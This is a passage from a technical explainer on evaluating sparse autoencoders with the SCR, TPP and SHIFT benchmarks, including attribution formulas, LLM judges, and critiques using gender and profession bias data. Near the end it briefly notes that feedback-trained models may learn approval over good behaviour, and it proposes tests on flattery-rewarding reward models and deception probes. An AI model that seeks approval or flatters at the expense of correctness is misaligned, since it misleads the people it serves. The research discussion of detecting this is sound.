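w · x̂ + b = Σ hₐ(dₐ · w) + constant

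Each latent contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction with the probe's weights. That dot product is the latent's alignment with the probe. The attribution score is the difference between the latent's average contribution on texts with the concept and on texts without it:

attribution of latent a = (dₐ · w) × (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it)

For example, a latent with an alignment of 0.5 that averages 1.2 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men has an attribution of 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.50. Another latent with an alignment of 0.9 that averages 2.0 and 1.9 has an attribution of 0.9 × (2.0 − 1.9) = 0.09. Zeroing the second latent lowers the probe's average output by 1.80 for women and 1.71 for men, which hardly brings the two groups closer together. Ranking by alignment alone would still put this latent first. Multiplying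 by the difference in averages gives low scores to latents that are similarly active on both groups.

If the probe is applied to the SAE's reconstruction, the scores of all the latents add up to the gap between the probe's average outputs on the two groups. Each score is the part of the gap that disappears when the tester zeroes that latent. This is exact for the probe's output but not for its accuracy, which also depends on how the outputs spread around the probe's cut-off. The method also requires the probe and the SAE to use the same layer. If the probe is applied to a later layer, the tester has to estimate each latent's effect from gradients, which takes many more forward and backward passes through the language model.

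SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of their attribution because the tester wants to remove both a latent for "he" and a latent for "she", which push a gender probe in opposite directions. TPP uses the signed value to select only latents that contribute positively to the class in question.

Averaging can understate the effect of narrow latents when a concept is split between them and a general latent, as in feature absorption. Suppose a latent has an alignment of 0.5 and fires at a value of 5 on 2% of women's biographies and never on men's. Its mean activation for women is 0.1, so its attribution is 0.05. Yet on the biographies where it fires, it adds 2.5 to the probe's output. A test that zeroes only the latents with the highest attributions can easily miss it, and information about gender would then remain in the representations of those biographies.

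### Three ways to choose the latents

Attribution gives a ranking. The designs differ in whether anyone then looks at what the top-ranked latents seem to mean.

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the original design in 2024 as SHIFT (Sparse Human Interpretable Feature Trimming). A person reads the cards of latents that have a large effect on the biased probe, and zeroes the latents that look irrelevant to the intended task. The method needs no labels for the misleading cue, because a person who sees a latent fire on "she" and "her" can tell that it has nothing to do with being a nurse.

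Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt gives this judge four worked examples and something close to a feature card, with the five texts from 10,000 random web samples that most activate the latent and the five output tokens that the latent most promotes. The judge summarises the texts and the tokens, discusses its decision and rates the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. A latent gets 4 if most of the texts and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept, and 1 if no text relates to it directly but single tokens are distantly connected to its general area.

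Karvonen and colleagues found that the judge often gave a 0 to related latents, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. This makes the filter very permissive, and they acknowledge that their judge has a lower bar than ordinary automated interpretability. One worked example in the prompt is a latent that fires on words about television and radio broadcasting, and the sample answer gives it a 4 for "filmmaker". Zeroing this latent might well damage a probe for filmmakers, but "filmmaker" would be a poor label for it.

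To refine the prompt, they labelled 60 examples by hand and studied the cases where the judge disagreed. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the judge and a person, corrected for chance, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, those values would mean raw agreement of 72% and 79%. Karvonen and colleagues treat anything above 0.4 as reasonable, so the gender figure only just passes. It may also be too high, because the paper doesn't make clear whether they measured agreement on the examples they had used to improve the prompt. Agreement with a person also shows only that the judge reads cards roughly as a person does, and if a card is misleading, they may both be wrong in the same way.

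The last option is to choose the latents by attribution alone. The tester trains a separate probe for the misleading cue, such as gender, and zeroes the latents with the highest absolute attributions to that probe. This requires reliable gender labels, as well as texts in which gender and profession vary independently, neither of which the person in SHIFT needs.

The judge had a limited effect on comparisons between SAEs. Across SAEs, the scores before and after its filter correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP. This is probably partly because the filter removed few latents. Karvonen and colleagues report that the judge rated most of the latents picked by attribution to the cue's own probe as interpretable, especially in SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100.

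The filter mattered more for an untrained SAE. Without the judge, a standard SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP for Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at a time, for an activation vector of only 2,304 numbers. Once training had made the SAE sparser, the results with and without the judge began to agree. The correlations above may therefore not hold for unusual dictionaries.

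Karvonen and colleagues dropped the judge from SAEBench to avoid its cost and possible biases. They justified this by noting that both people and language models had found the latents picked by attribution interpretable and well matched to the concepts. Without the judge, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE and TPP about two on a single consumer graphics card, after some initial setup.

### Testing a label and testing a dictionary

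Dropping the judge also means that the test doesn't check whether the labels on the feature cards are correct. Suppose attribution picks 20 latents, and zeroing them stops the probe from detecting gender while leaving profession information intact. The dictionary then keeps gender, or at least the part of it that this probe reads, in a small group of latents. The result would be the same even if all 20 labels were wrong. For example, a latent labelled "medical vocabulary" might carry a good deal of gender information. Attribution would then find it and the score would go up, despite the wrong label.

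Only a selection that uses the label can test the label. How strong the test is depends on how much of the selection the label controls:

| How the tester chooses latents | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Attribution alone | The dictionary keeps the concept in a few latents |
| Attribution makes a shortlist, then a person or a language model reads the cards | The same, and perhaps that the cards helped to sort the shortlist |
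| Cards alone | The labels lead to latents that carry the concept |

SHIFT belongs in the middle row, with or without a human reader. The cards are used only to sort latents that attribution has already linked to the probe, so SHIFT never tests labels outside the shortlist. If the reader rejects only a few latents, their choices have little effect on the score. To find out whether the cards contributed anything, the tester would have to compare the latents the reader kept with those they rejected, or with the same number drawn at random from the shortlist.

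To test the label "gender", the reader would have to be told to pick latents that appear to represent gender. In SHIFT, the reader instead looks for latents that are unrelated to the intended task of predicting profession. The reader could therefore zero a latent that fires on commas without claiming that it represents gender.

Huang and colleagues ran a test of the kind in the last row when they chose neurons by their GPT-4 labels and checked whether changing those neurons changed the model's answers. The equivalent test for SAE latents would be to choose them from their cards without seeing the attributions, zero them and measure how much accuracy the probe loses. If it loses little, either the labels were misleading or the dictionary never isolated the concept. Running the attribution-only test on the same SAE with the same number of latents would help to separate these explanations. If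 zeroing 20 latents chosen by attribution erases gender but zeroing 20 chosen from the cards doesn't, the problem is with the cards rather than the dictionary.

Researchers use SAEBench to test dictionaries. For example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to SAEs when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output. It relies mainly on probes that read only a few latents, and uses SCR and TPP as supporting evidence on whether the latents remain useful. This use of the scores is reasonable because it makes no claim about what any particular latent means.

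### How many latents to zero

The number of latents to zero, called top-N, has no obvious right value. Zeroing too few leaves part of the concept in place, while zeroing too many damages other concepts, much as INLP did when it removed hundreds of directions to hide one grammatical property. Zeroing 500 latents can affect up to 500 directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues increased N until the differences between the SAEs' results were statistically significant. They needed more latents for larger models and used up to 50 on Gemma-2-2B. They call the choice of N an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should devote to one concept. Their rule is somewhat circular, because they picked N to produce a separation between SAE designs and then present the clear separation as evidence that the scores work. The rule doesn't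 determine which design scores higher, so the order of the designs is better evidence than the size of the gaps.

SAEBench tries values of N from 5 to 500 and reports results for N = 20 in its main text, because a person could realistically inspect that many latents. This makes sense if the aim is to predict how useful the SAE would be to a person, even though nobody inspects the latents during the test. However, a fixed N is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, since 20 latents are about 0.5% of 4,000 and 0.03% of 65,000. A larger dictionary may also split gender across more and narrower latents. Rankings of SAEs can change with N, so a score at a single value is hard to interpret.

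### The part that the SAE fails to reconstruct

An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, and the tester has to decide what to do with the remainder. In SCR and TPP, Karvonen and colleagues typically calculate the reconstruction error x − x̂ first, zero the chosen latents, decode, and then add the error back. The edited activation is

(x̂ − Σ hₐdₐ) + (x − x̂) = x − Σ hₐdₐ

where the sum covers only the zeroed latents. This is the original activation minus exactly what those latents contributed. Without this step, replacing the activation with a poor reconstruction could change the probe's accuracy before the tester had zeroed anything. An SAE that failed to encode gender at all would then appear to erase it.

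Adding the error back has the opposite effect on concepts that the SAE captures only in part. In the earlier example, latent A fired at 2 and contributed (2, 0) to the activation (5, 4). If it fires at only 1.5, the reconstruction is (4.5, 4) and the error is (0.5, 0). Zeroing latent A leaves (3, 4), and adding the error back gives (3.5, 4). A quarter of the original contribution stays in the activation, and zeroing other latents can't remove it. This seems fair, because an SAE that leaves part of a concept in its error hasn't fully isolated that concept.

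Not every evaluation adds the error back. Karvonen and colleagues leave it out of RAVEL, another SAEBench evaluation, because including it lowered the scores. RAVEL edits one fact about a person or city and checks that other facts don't change. The 2024 paper describes applying the probe directly to the SAE's output and doesn't mention adding the error back.

### Conflicting descriptions of the same benchmark

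Chanin, who is also a co-author of SAEBench, describes several of these steps differently from the SAEBench paper:

| Step | SAEBench paper | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing latents for SCR | Highest absolute attribution to a probe for the misleading cue | Largest difference in mean activation with and without the cue |
| What the TPP probes read | The model's activations | The SAE's latents |
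| Professions in TPP | Five | Four |
| Main value of N | 20 | 10 |

The first difference matters most. Suppose a latent's mean activation is 1.5 higher on women's biographies than on men's, but its alignment with the gender probe is only 0.1. It ranks above both latents in the worked example by mean activation, since their differences are 1.0 and 0.1, but its attribution score is 0.15, well below the first latent's 0.50. Selecting by mean activation therefore favours latents that fire with the concept, whether or not they add anything that the probe uses. This method ignores the decoder, a weakness it shares with most automated interpretability scores.

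The disagreement is probably about wording rather than procedure. Chanin's results for one SAE nearly matched those the SAEBench team had published, with an SCR score at N = 10 of 0.287 against 0.284. So he was most likely running the same selection step, but we can't tell from the match which description of it is correct. According to the *SAE Bench* documentation, each evaluation keeps its default settings in its own configuration file, and a separate version of the code reproduces the paper's results. Anyone interpreting an SCR score in detail should read the selection step in the version of the code that produced it.

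## Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

SCR automates an experiment in which people read feature cards and decided which latents to remove. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Their method, SHIFT, is designed to correct a biased classifier without collecting better training data. An earlier version of the paper (2024) covered only Pythia-70M and had no control with random latents.

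Most methods for correcting a bias need some labelled examples in which the misleading cue would give the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method for cases in which nobody has such examples. They can be missing when each class of data comes from a different source, so that quirks of the source always match the label. Marks and colleagues also mention language models trained on human feedback. If approval and good behaviour coincide in every training example, nobody can tell from the data which of the two the model has learned to produce.

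### From a biased probe to a shortlist

The classifier is a linear probe on the language model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses. For Pythia-70M, the probe uses activations from layer 4, which gave the best accuracy on held-out biographies with the same bias. For Gemma-2-2B, many layers did equally well on such biographies, so Marks and colleagues chose layer 22, where the probe did worst on a balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement. This was the only choice for which they used balanced data.

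For Pythia-70M, they had 16 SAEs with 32,768 latents each. One covers the embeddings, and the others cover the attention output, the MLP output (from the other main part of a layer) and the running total between layers, called the residual stream, in each of layers 0 to 4. That makes more than half a million latents, so they needed a shortlist. They defined the effect of latent a on a text x as

effect of a = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

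where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier gets worse without the latent. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every latent, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between the latent's actual value and zero. They added up the effects over the tokens in each text, averaged over texts and kept the latents with large average effects in either direction. This left 67 latents on Pythia-70M and 46 on Gemma-2-2B.

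The shortlist includes latents for both gender and profession, because both help the classifier on biased data. Marks and colleagues looked up each latent's card on Neuronpedia and judged whether it was relevant to telling professors from nurses. They removed a latent in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", and kept one in layer 2 that fires on nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant.

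Some latents on Gemma-2-2B fire mainly or only on the marker that opens every text. These latents can have large effects, but their cards make little sense, so the researchers neither annotated nor ablated them. Choosing latents by their cards therefore limits ablation to those that annotators can interpret.

They zeroed the irrelevant latents inside the language model and let the later layers run on the changed activations. As an optional last step, they trained a new probe on the same biased biographies, using activations from the ablated model.

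### What happened to the classifier

The table gives accuracies in percent on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The ideal gender accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst: Pythia | Worst: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
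| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
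| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a probe trained on balanced data, which SHIFT isn't allowed to use. With retraining, SHIFT matches the oracle's profession accuracy for both models.

The ablation alone worked much better on Pythia-70M than on Gemma-2-2B. The sum of profession and gender accuracy shows why. As with the SCR probes, it equals the classifier's accuracy on people who fit its training data, meaning male professors and female nurses, plus one half. That makes it possible to work out profession accuracy separately for the two halves of the balanced set:

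| Classifier | Pythia: male professors, female nurses | Pythia: female professors, male nurses | Gemma: male professors, female nurses | Gemma: female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| SHIFT | 92.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 95.1% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 92.6% |

On Gemma-2-2B, removing 43 latents lowered the classifier's accuracy by 22 points on the people it had almost always classified correctly. A new probe on the same ablated activations recovered nearly all of that accuracy, so the ablation can't have destroyed the information about profession. Accuracy probably fell because the old probe's weights and cut-off no longer suited the changed activations.

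Retraining also tests the erasure. Gender predicts the label perfectly in the biased set, so a new probe could have relied on it again. Its gender accuracy stayed near 50%, so gender had become much harder to read than profession, though not necessarily absent. A stricter test would train a probe directly on gender labels after the ablation, because a probe that can rely on profession is unlikely to use a faint trace of gender.

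The concept bottleneck is a rival method that also needs no balanced data. It describes each biography by its similarity to 20 keywords about nursing and academic work, such as "triage" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those 20 numbers alone. The user chooses which concepts the classifier should use, rather than finding what to remove. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept bottleneck did far better than SHIFT without retraining, but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

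Marks and colleagues also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron skyline instead uses the balanced set to pick the neurons that matter most for gender, and replaces their values with averages. On Gemma-2-2B, this made the classifier worse. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession, the kind of entanglement SAEs are supposed to undo.

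### How much the cards contributed

The feature skyline uses the same shortlist as SHIFT but selects latents using labels instead of a human reader's judgment. It removes the 55 latents (43 on Gemma-2-2B) with the largest effects on gender accuracy in the balanced set. On Pythia-70M, it reached the same profession accuracy as the human selection. Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT chose the best, or nearly the best, latents to remove.

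This is weaker evidence for the cards than it looks. Any two sets of 55 latents from a list of 67 share at least 43, because each leaves out only 12. On Gemma-2-2B, any two sets of 43 from the 46 share at least 40. Someone who chose at random would have removed mostly the same latents as the skyline. The reader's contribution was to choose which few latents to keep, and the experiment doesn't compare that choice with removing the whole shortlist or keeping 12 at random.

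The control with random latents doesn't fill this gap. Removing 55 random latents had almost no effect, so the researchers must have drawn them from the full dictionaries, because any 55 latents from the shortlist would have included at least 43 that SHIFT removed. Most latents in those dictionaries are also inactive on any given text, with only 12% to 45% firing on a batch of 512 tokens, depending on the SAE. The control therefore shows that it matters which 55 latents are removed, but the shortlist alone could explain that result.

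Worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the cards helped, at least on Pythia-70M. The human selection reached 76.0% and the skyline 62.9%, although the two sets differ by at most 12 latents. The skyline is therefore not an upper limit on what a reader can achieve. It ranks latents only by their effect on gender, so it will remove a latent that also helps with profession, which a reader will keep after seeing nursing terms on its card. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the skyline scored higher, with 56.7% against 50.0% for the human selection. Together, the two models do not clearly show whether reading cards is better or worse than using labels.

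Even a clear win for the reader would not have confirmed the latents' labels, because the reader only had to rule out a link to professors or nurses. The people reading the cards also knew what to look for, since Marks and colleagues did the annotation themselves, on a dataset they had built so that gender would be the misleading cue. The experiment therefore shows only that informed readers can sort a shortlist of latents. SHIFT may also work when nobody knows the cue beforehand, as Marks and colleagues suggest, but this experiment did not test that.

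These cards were also unusually easy to read. The team asked machine-learning researchers from an AI safety Slack channel to rate the interpretability of various units from 0 to 100. The 30 Pythia latents with the largest effects on this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons. A human reader would have more trouble with tasks that depend on less readable latents.

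### Turning the experiment into a score

To compare SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues needed one number that didn't depend on how hard a particular pair of professions was. They took the accuracy that the ablation restores as a share of the accuracy that the bias had cost:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of the oracle − accuracy of the biased probe)

All three accuracies are for the intended label on balanced data, and the oracle is a probe trained directly on that label. The score is 0 if the ablation leaves the biased probe's accuracy unchanged, 1 if the ablation raises it to the oracle's accuracy, and negative if the ablation lowers it.

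For professors and nurses on Pythia-70M, the best SAE in the 2024 paper raised profession accuracy from 0.72 to 0.91. If the oracle's accuracy is 0.95, which is an assumption for this example, then

SCR = (0.91 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.72) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

so zeroing the gender latents restored 83% of the lost accuracy. The answer depends a good deal on the oracle. With an oracle at 0.93 it would be 0.90, and with one at 0.97 it would be 0.76.

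SCR is a narrower test than SHIFT. SHIFT removes latents at many places in the language model and lets the effects carry through later layers, whereas SCR ablates latents from a single SAE at the layer the probe reads and has no retraining step. The standard version in SAEBench also chooses latents using a probe trained on the misleading cue. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this corresponds to the feature skyline in the original experiment, so SCR automates that condition and omits the human judgement that SHIFT is named for.

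In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues want the score to reflect both completeness (a small set of latents captures the whole concept) and isolation (different concepts have different latents). Profession accuracy depends on both, because it falls if remaining gender information misleads the probe or if profession information is lost. But the score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

Without retraining, the SHIFT result on Gemma-2-2B would score only (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30, although gender accuracy fell almost to chance, because the ablation disrupted the probe. An ablation that left most of the bias in place could get the same score. If it didn't change accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and raised accuracy on the other half only from 35.8% to 52.4%, it would also score 0.30, but the probe's gender accuracy would still be 73.6%. Anyone interpreting a middling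 SCR score should therefore look at both profession and gender accuracy, and at what happens after retraining.

None of this rules out comparing SAEs by their average scores over many pairs of classes. But such comparisons may be unreliable for other reasons, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR as a benchmark.

### Why Gemma's profession latents go instead

The worked example removes gender, but on Gemma-2-2B Karvonen and colleagues removed profession, because the probes there relied on it more. The table gives the accuracies of the biased probes before and after the best ablation with any SAE, along with the score that would result from an oracle accuracy of 0.95 in every case:

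| Model and pair | Concept removed | Gender, before → after | Profession, before → after | SCR with an assumed oracle of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | Gender | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | Gender | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | Profession | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | Profession | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.96 |

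The Gemma probe for professors and nurses classified profession with an accuracy of 0.86, and removing gender could have raised this to about 0.95 at most. Because the biased probe and the oracle differ by only 0.09, a change of one percentage point in accuracy would move the score by 0.11, and small chance variations in training could easily hide the differences between SAEs. Gender accuracy started at 0.64, which left much more room for improvement. The tester therefore treats profession as the misleading cue and gender as the intended label, and calculates the score from the gender accuracies.

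The method still works when gender and profession swap roles. The two coincide perfectly in the biased set, so the data don't determine which is the misleading cue. The tester decides that, and for a benchmark it makes sense to remove whichever concept the probe relies on more.

Whether a probe on Gemma-2-2B favours profession or gender depends as much on the probe as on the language model. The probe that Karvonen and colleagues trained on layer 19 favoured profession, but this does not show that the model represents profession more strongly than gender. Marks and colleagues trained a probe on the same model for the same two professions, and its accuracy was 81.9% for gender and 67.7% for profession. They used different training settings and layer 22, which they had picked for its poor generalisation.

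### A task that a word list can solve

A person's gender is usually clear from a few words in their biography, such as "she", "his" or "Mrs". An SAE can therefore do well on this task with only a few latents that detect those words, even if no latent represents gender as an abstract concept. Success would then be poor evidence that SAEs can separate such concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They reran the SHIFT task on Pythia-70M with SAEs at different places in the model and measured profession accuracy on balanced data. The standard SAEs here are the ReLU design:

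| Where the ablation takes place | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Standard SAEs on the embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAE on the embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs on layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard SAEs on layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Standard SAEs on layers 3–4, residual stream only | 79% |
| One TopK SAE on layer 4, residual stream | 90% |

The full set of standard SAEs gains 29 points, and the embedding SAE alone gains 27. In Pythia-70M, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so a latent at that stage can only respond to particular tokens. It can't reflect who "she" refers to, or whether the sentence is about a man who admires his mother. Zeroing such latents removes part of the vectors for certain words before the model processes them. This is close to what Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues did to word embeddings in 2016.

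Ten of the original 55 latents come from the embedding SAE. Critics of SHIFT found that zeroing only those ten gives a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Zeroing only the other 45 gives 84% and 58.5%, so removing the ten word-level latents helps the worst group more than removing all the others.

The critics then tried a method without SAEs. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the biased set as before. On layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. A person with a list of gendered words can therefore match SHIFT without training an SAE, though the choice of layer matters. The same deletion gave only 86.5% on layer 4, where SHIFT's probe was.

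The intended task, telling professors from nurses, also apparently requires only knowing which words a biography contains. Using another model, the critics trained a probe on averaged word embeddings alone, and after the deletion it classified profession with 92.7% accuracy. The experiment therefore makes little use of what a language model computes.

The TopK SAE in the last row of the table works on layer 4, after most of the model's processing, and does better than the 16 standard SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues present this as evidence that a single SAE with a better design can remove the cue, but it doesn't show that the SAE's latents are more abstract. A latent in layer 4 can still fire mainly on "she", just as Heap and colleagues found latents for single tokens in networks with random weights. Because the probe averages over all tokens, removing what such latents add at each pronoun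 may be enough to change its output.

### What the defence concedes

Defenders of SHIFT accept that deleting words works as well on this task, but point out that the experiment still tested whether SHIFT works. It could have failed if the ablation had left enough information about gender for the retrained probe to find, and that didn't happen. The deletion result shows only how SHIFT compares with a simpler method on one easy dataset.

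SHIFT may not work on harder tasks where no word list is available, and the defenders are right to be cautious about claiming that it will. If SHIFT succeeded here because ablating the latents for "she" amounts to deleting "she", it may fail where deletion fails.

There is limited evidence that SHIFT can do more than remove latents that detect particular words. The standard SAEs on layers 0–4 reach 84% without the embedding SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used no embedding SAE, and SHIFT with retraining still matched the oracle. But latents in later layers often detect words too. The researchers annotated many of the latents on the Pythia shortlist as detecting gendered pronouns or names.

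SHIFT has one practical advantage over a word list. Deleting listed words only works if someone already suspects that gender is the cue, whereas a shortlist of latents could reveal a cue nobody had thought of. For example, a reader who finds 20 latents for female pronouns in a profession classifier will know that something is wrong.

SAEs aren't the only way to find such cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes shortcuts as rules that a computer can check against the text, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method then removes each shortcut from the input and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. No person has to suggest or label anything. In tests on whether one sentence contradicts another, it recovered known biases, such as reliance on negation words, and found that BERT used some cues that RoBERTa, a related model, ignored.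 Its rules describe surface patterns in text, and the cues in the biographies are also surface patterns. SHIFT would therefore have an advantage in discovery only for cues that no simple rule about the text can express.

### What a harder test would need

A better test would use a misleading cue that depends on context, so that deleting a list of words doesn't remove it. Testers can check this before they use an SAE. The dataset is too easy if a probe trained on the edited text already does as well as the oracle, or if ablating embedding latents restores most of the accuracy. A probe on averaged word embeddings should also do badly at predicting the intended label.

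Karvonen and colleagues partly address this by adding Amazon reviews, with sentiment in place of gender. Sentiment depends more on context, since "not worth the money" and "worth the money" share most of their words. The team reports that its main findings held on these reviews. But words like "excellent" and "refund" still reveal a lot about sentiment, and the results would be more convincing next to a baseline that deletes such words. The objection probably applies less to the reversed test on Gemma-2-2B than to the Pythia version, because no short list of words covers everything that distinguishes an architect's biography from a journalist's. Occupational vocabulary may still account for most of the difference.

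The critics would prefer concepts closer to the problem that motivated SHIFT. They suggest stopping a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, from rewarding flattery while it still rewards correctness. No list of words separates flattery from a correct answer that agrees with the user, so success on this task would be hard to explain by token-level latents. They also suggest improving a probe for deception.

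The cards would be harder to interpret in such a test. In the original experiment, readers saw example texts from a large general corpus, which surely includes women who aren't nurses. This arguably gave them some of the information that SHIFT is supposed to do without, although Marks and colleagues stress that they used no additional labelled data. The extra information hardly matters for gender. Even if readers saw only the biased biographies, they wouldn't seriously consider that a latent that fired on "she" might respond only to pronouns that refer to nurses. With flattery, however, a latent could plausibly respond either to agreement in general or only to agreement that happens to be wrong, and a reader could tell which only by seeing examples of both correct and mistaken agreement.

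*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the professor and nurse biographies from Bias in Bios to compare its method, CircuitLasso, with SHIFT. CircuitLasso's profession accuracy is about as good as SHIFT's and sometimes slightly better, and its gender accuracy stays near 50%. It also needs fewer latents and much less computing time. These reductions are useful, but accuracy on this dataset can't show whether either method would remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

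## Damaging one class's probe while sparing the others

Few datasets have the paired labels that SCR needs, so Karvonen and colleagues added Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) in their 2024 paper. TPP needs only a dataset with several classes, such as news articles sorted by topic.

TPP also differs from SCR in that a good ablation damages a sound probe, rather than repairing a biased one, and leaves the probes for the other classes unaffected.

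### From probes to a grid of accuracy drops

The tester starts by training one linear probe per class. The dentist probe, for example, separates dentists' biographies from a random mix of other people's. A_j is the accuracy of class j's probe before any ablation.

For each class, the tester then picks the N latents with the highest attribution to that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues use the signed attribution in TPP to select only latents that contribute to the class, but the sign doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a latent for courtroom vocabulary has an alignment of −0.5 with the dentist probe, and its average activation is 0.1 on dentists' biographies and 1.1 on the others. Its attribution is −0.5 × (0.1 − 1.1) = +0.5, so it could be picked for the dentist class, and zeroing it might well damage the attorney probe. Neither the 2024 paper nor the SAEBench paper describes a step that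 excludes such latents, though the code may contain one.

The tester zeroes the dentist latents and runs every probe again, with its old weights and cut-off. Then the tester restores those latents, zeroes the next class's latents and repeats the measurements. A_{i,j} is the accuracy of the probe for class j after the ablation of the latents for class i, and A_j − A_{i,j} is the drop. With five classes this gives 25 drops. Five of them are intended, because the ablation and the probe belong to the same class, and the other 20 are side effects. The score is

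TPP = mean of (A_j − A_{i,j}) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_{i,j}) where i ≠ j

### Two dictionaries compared

Here is a made-up grid of drops for dictionary A on three professions:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Architect | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Dentist | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The intended drops, on the diagonal, average 0.15. The other six average 0.02, so dictionary A scores 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13.

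In dictionary B, the intended drops average 0.30 and the others 0.22, so the dictionary scores only 0.08. Its ablations do twice as much damage to the intended probes as dictionary A's do, but 11 times as much to the rest.

Dictionary A deserves the better score as a test of whether classes have separate latents, but its ablations don't erase much. If its probes started at an accuracy of 0.95, they still average 0.80 after the ablation, far above chance. A third dictionary with average drops of 0.45 and 0.32 would also score 0.13, but its ablations would remove almost all the information about the intended class and a good deal about the others. It therefore helps to look at both averages before interpreting the difference between them.

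Averaging the side effects can also hide a complete failure to separate two classes. If zeroing the accountant latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.30, and zeroing the attorney latents does the same to the accountant probe, those two drops add 2 × 0.30 / 20 = 0.03 to the average with five classes, but 2 × 0.30 / 6 = 0.10 with three. TPP scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare.

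### Which formula to believe

The formula above differs from the one Karvonen and colleagues printed in 2024, which uses maxima instead of means and subtracts the accuracies in the opposite order, as A_{i,j} − A_j. The printed formula makes every drop in accuracy negative, so the maximum picks out the smallest drop. Dictionary A would score −0.10 − 0.00 = −0.10, and a dictionary that isolated its classes better would usually score even lower. The paper's text treats higher scores as better, so the reversed subtraction is almost certainly a mistake. The maxima may also be a mistake, or the definition may have changed later.

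In the appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the maxima with means but kept the sign. That formula would give dictionaries A and B scores of −0.13 and −0.08, which puts B ahead. Gupte and colleagues, who ran TPP with the SAEBench software, define TPP with means and accuracy drops, as above.

The software's output agrees with them. A results file on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data, lists an average intended drop of 0.2745, an average drop for the other probes of 0.0730 and a total of 0.2015, which is the difference. The file also gives the intended drops for five professions (0.397, 0.389, 0.367, 0.443 and 0.425), and their mean is the 0.404 it reports for all the biographies. At least for that version of the code, this shows that the score subtracts the second drop from the first and that both are averages. It also supports the SAEBench paper's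 count of five professions over the four in Chanin's audit.

### What a real score consists of

The same file shows how the two averages change with the number of latents. It covers one Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents, on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B:

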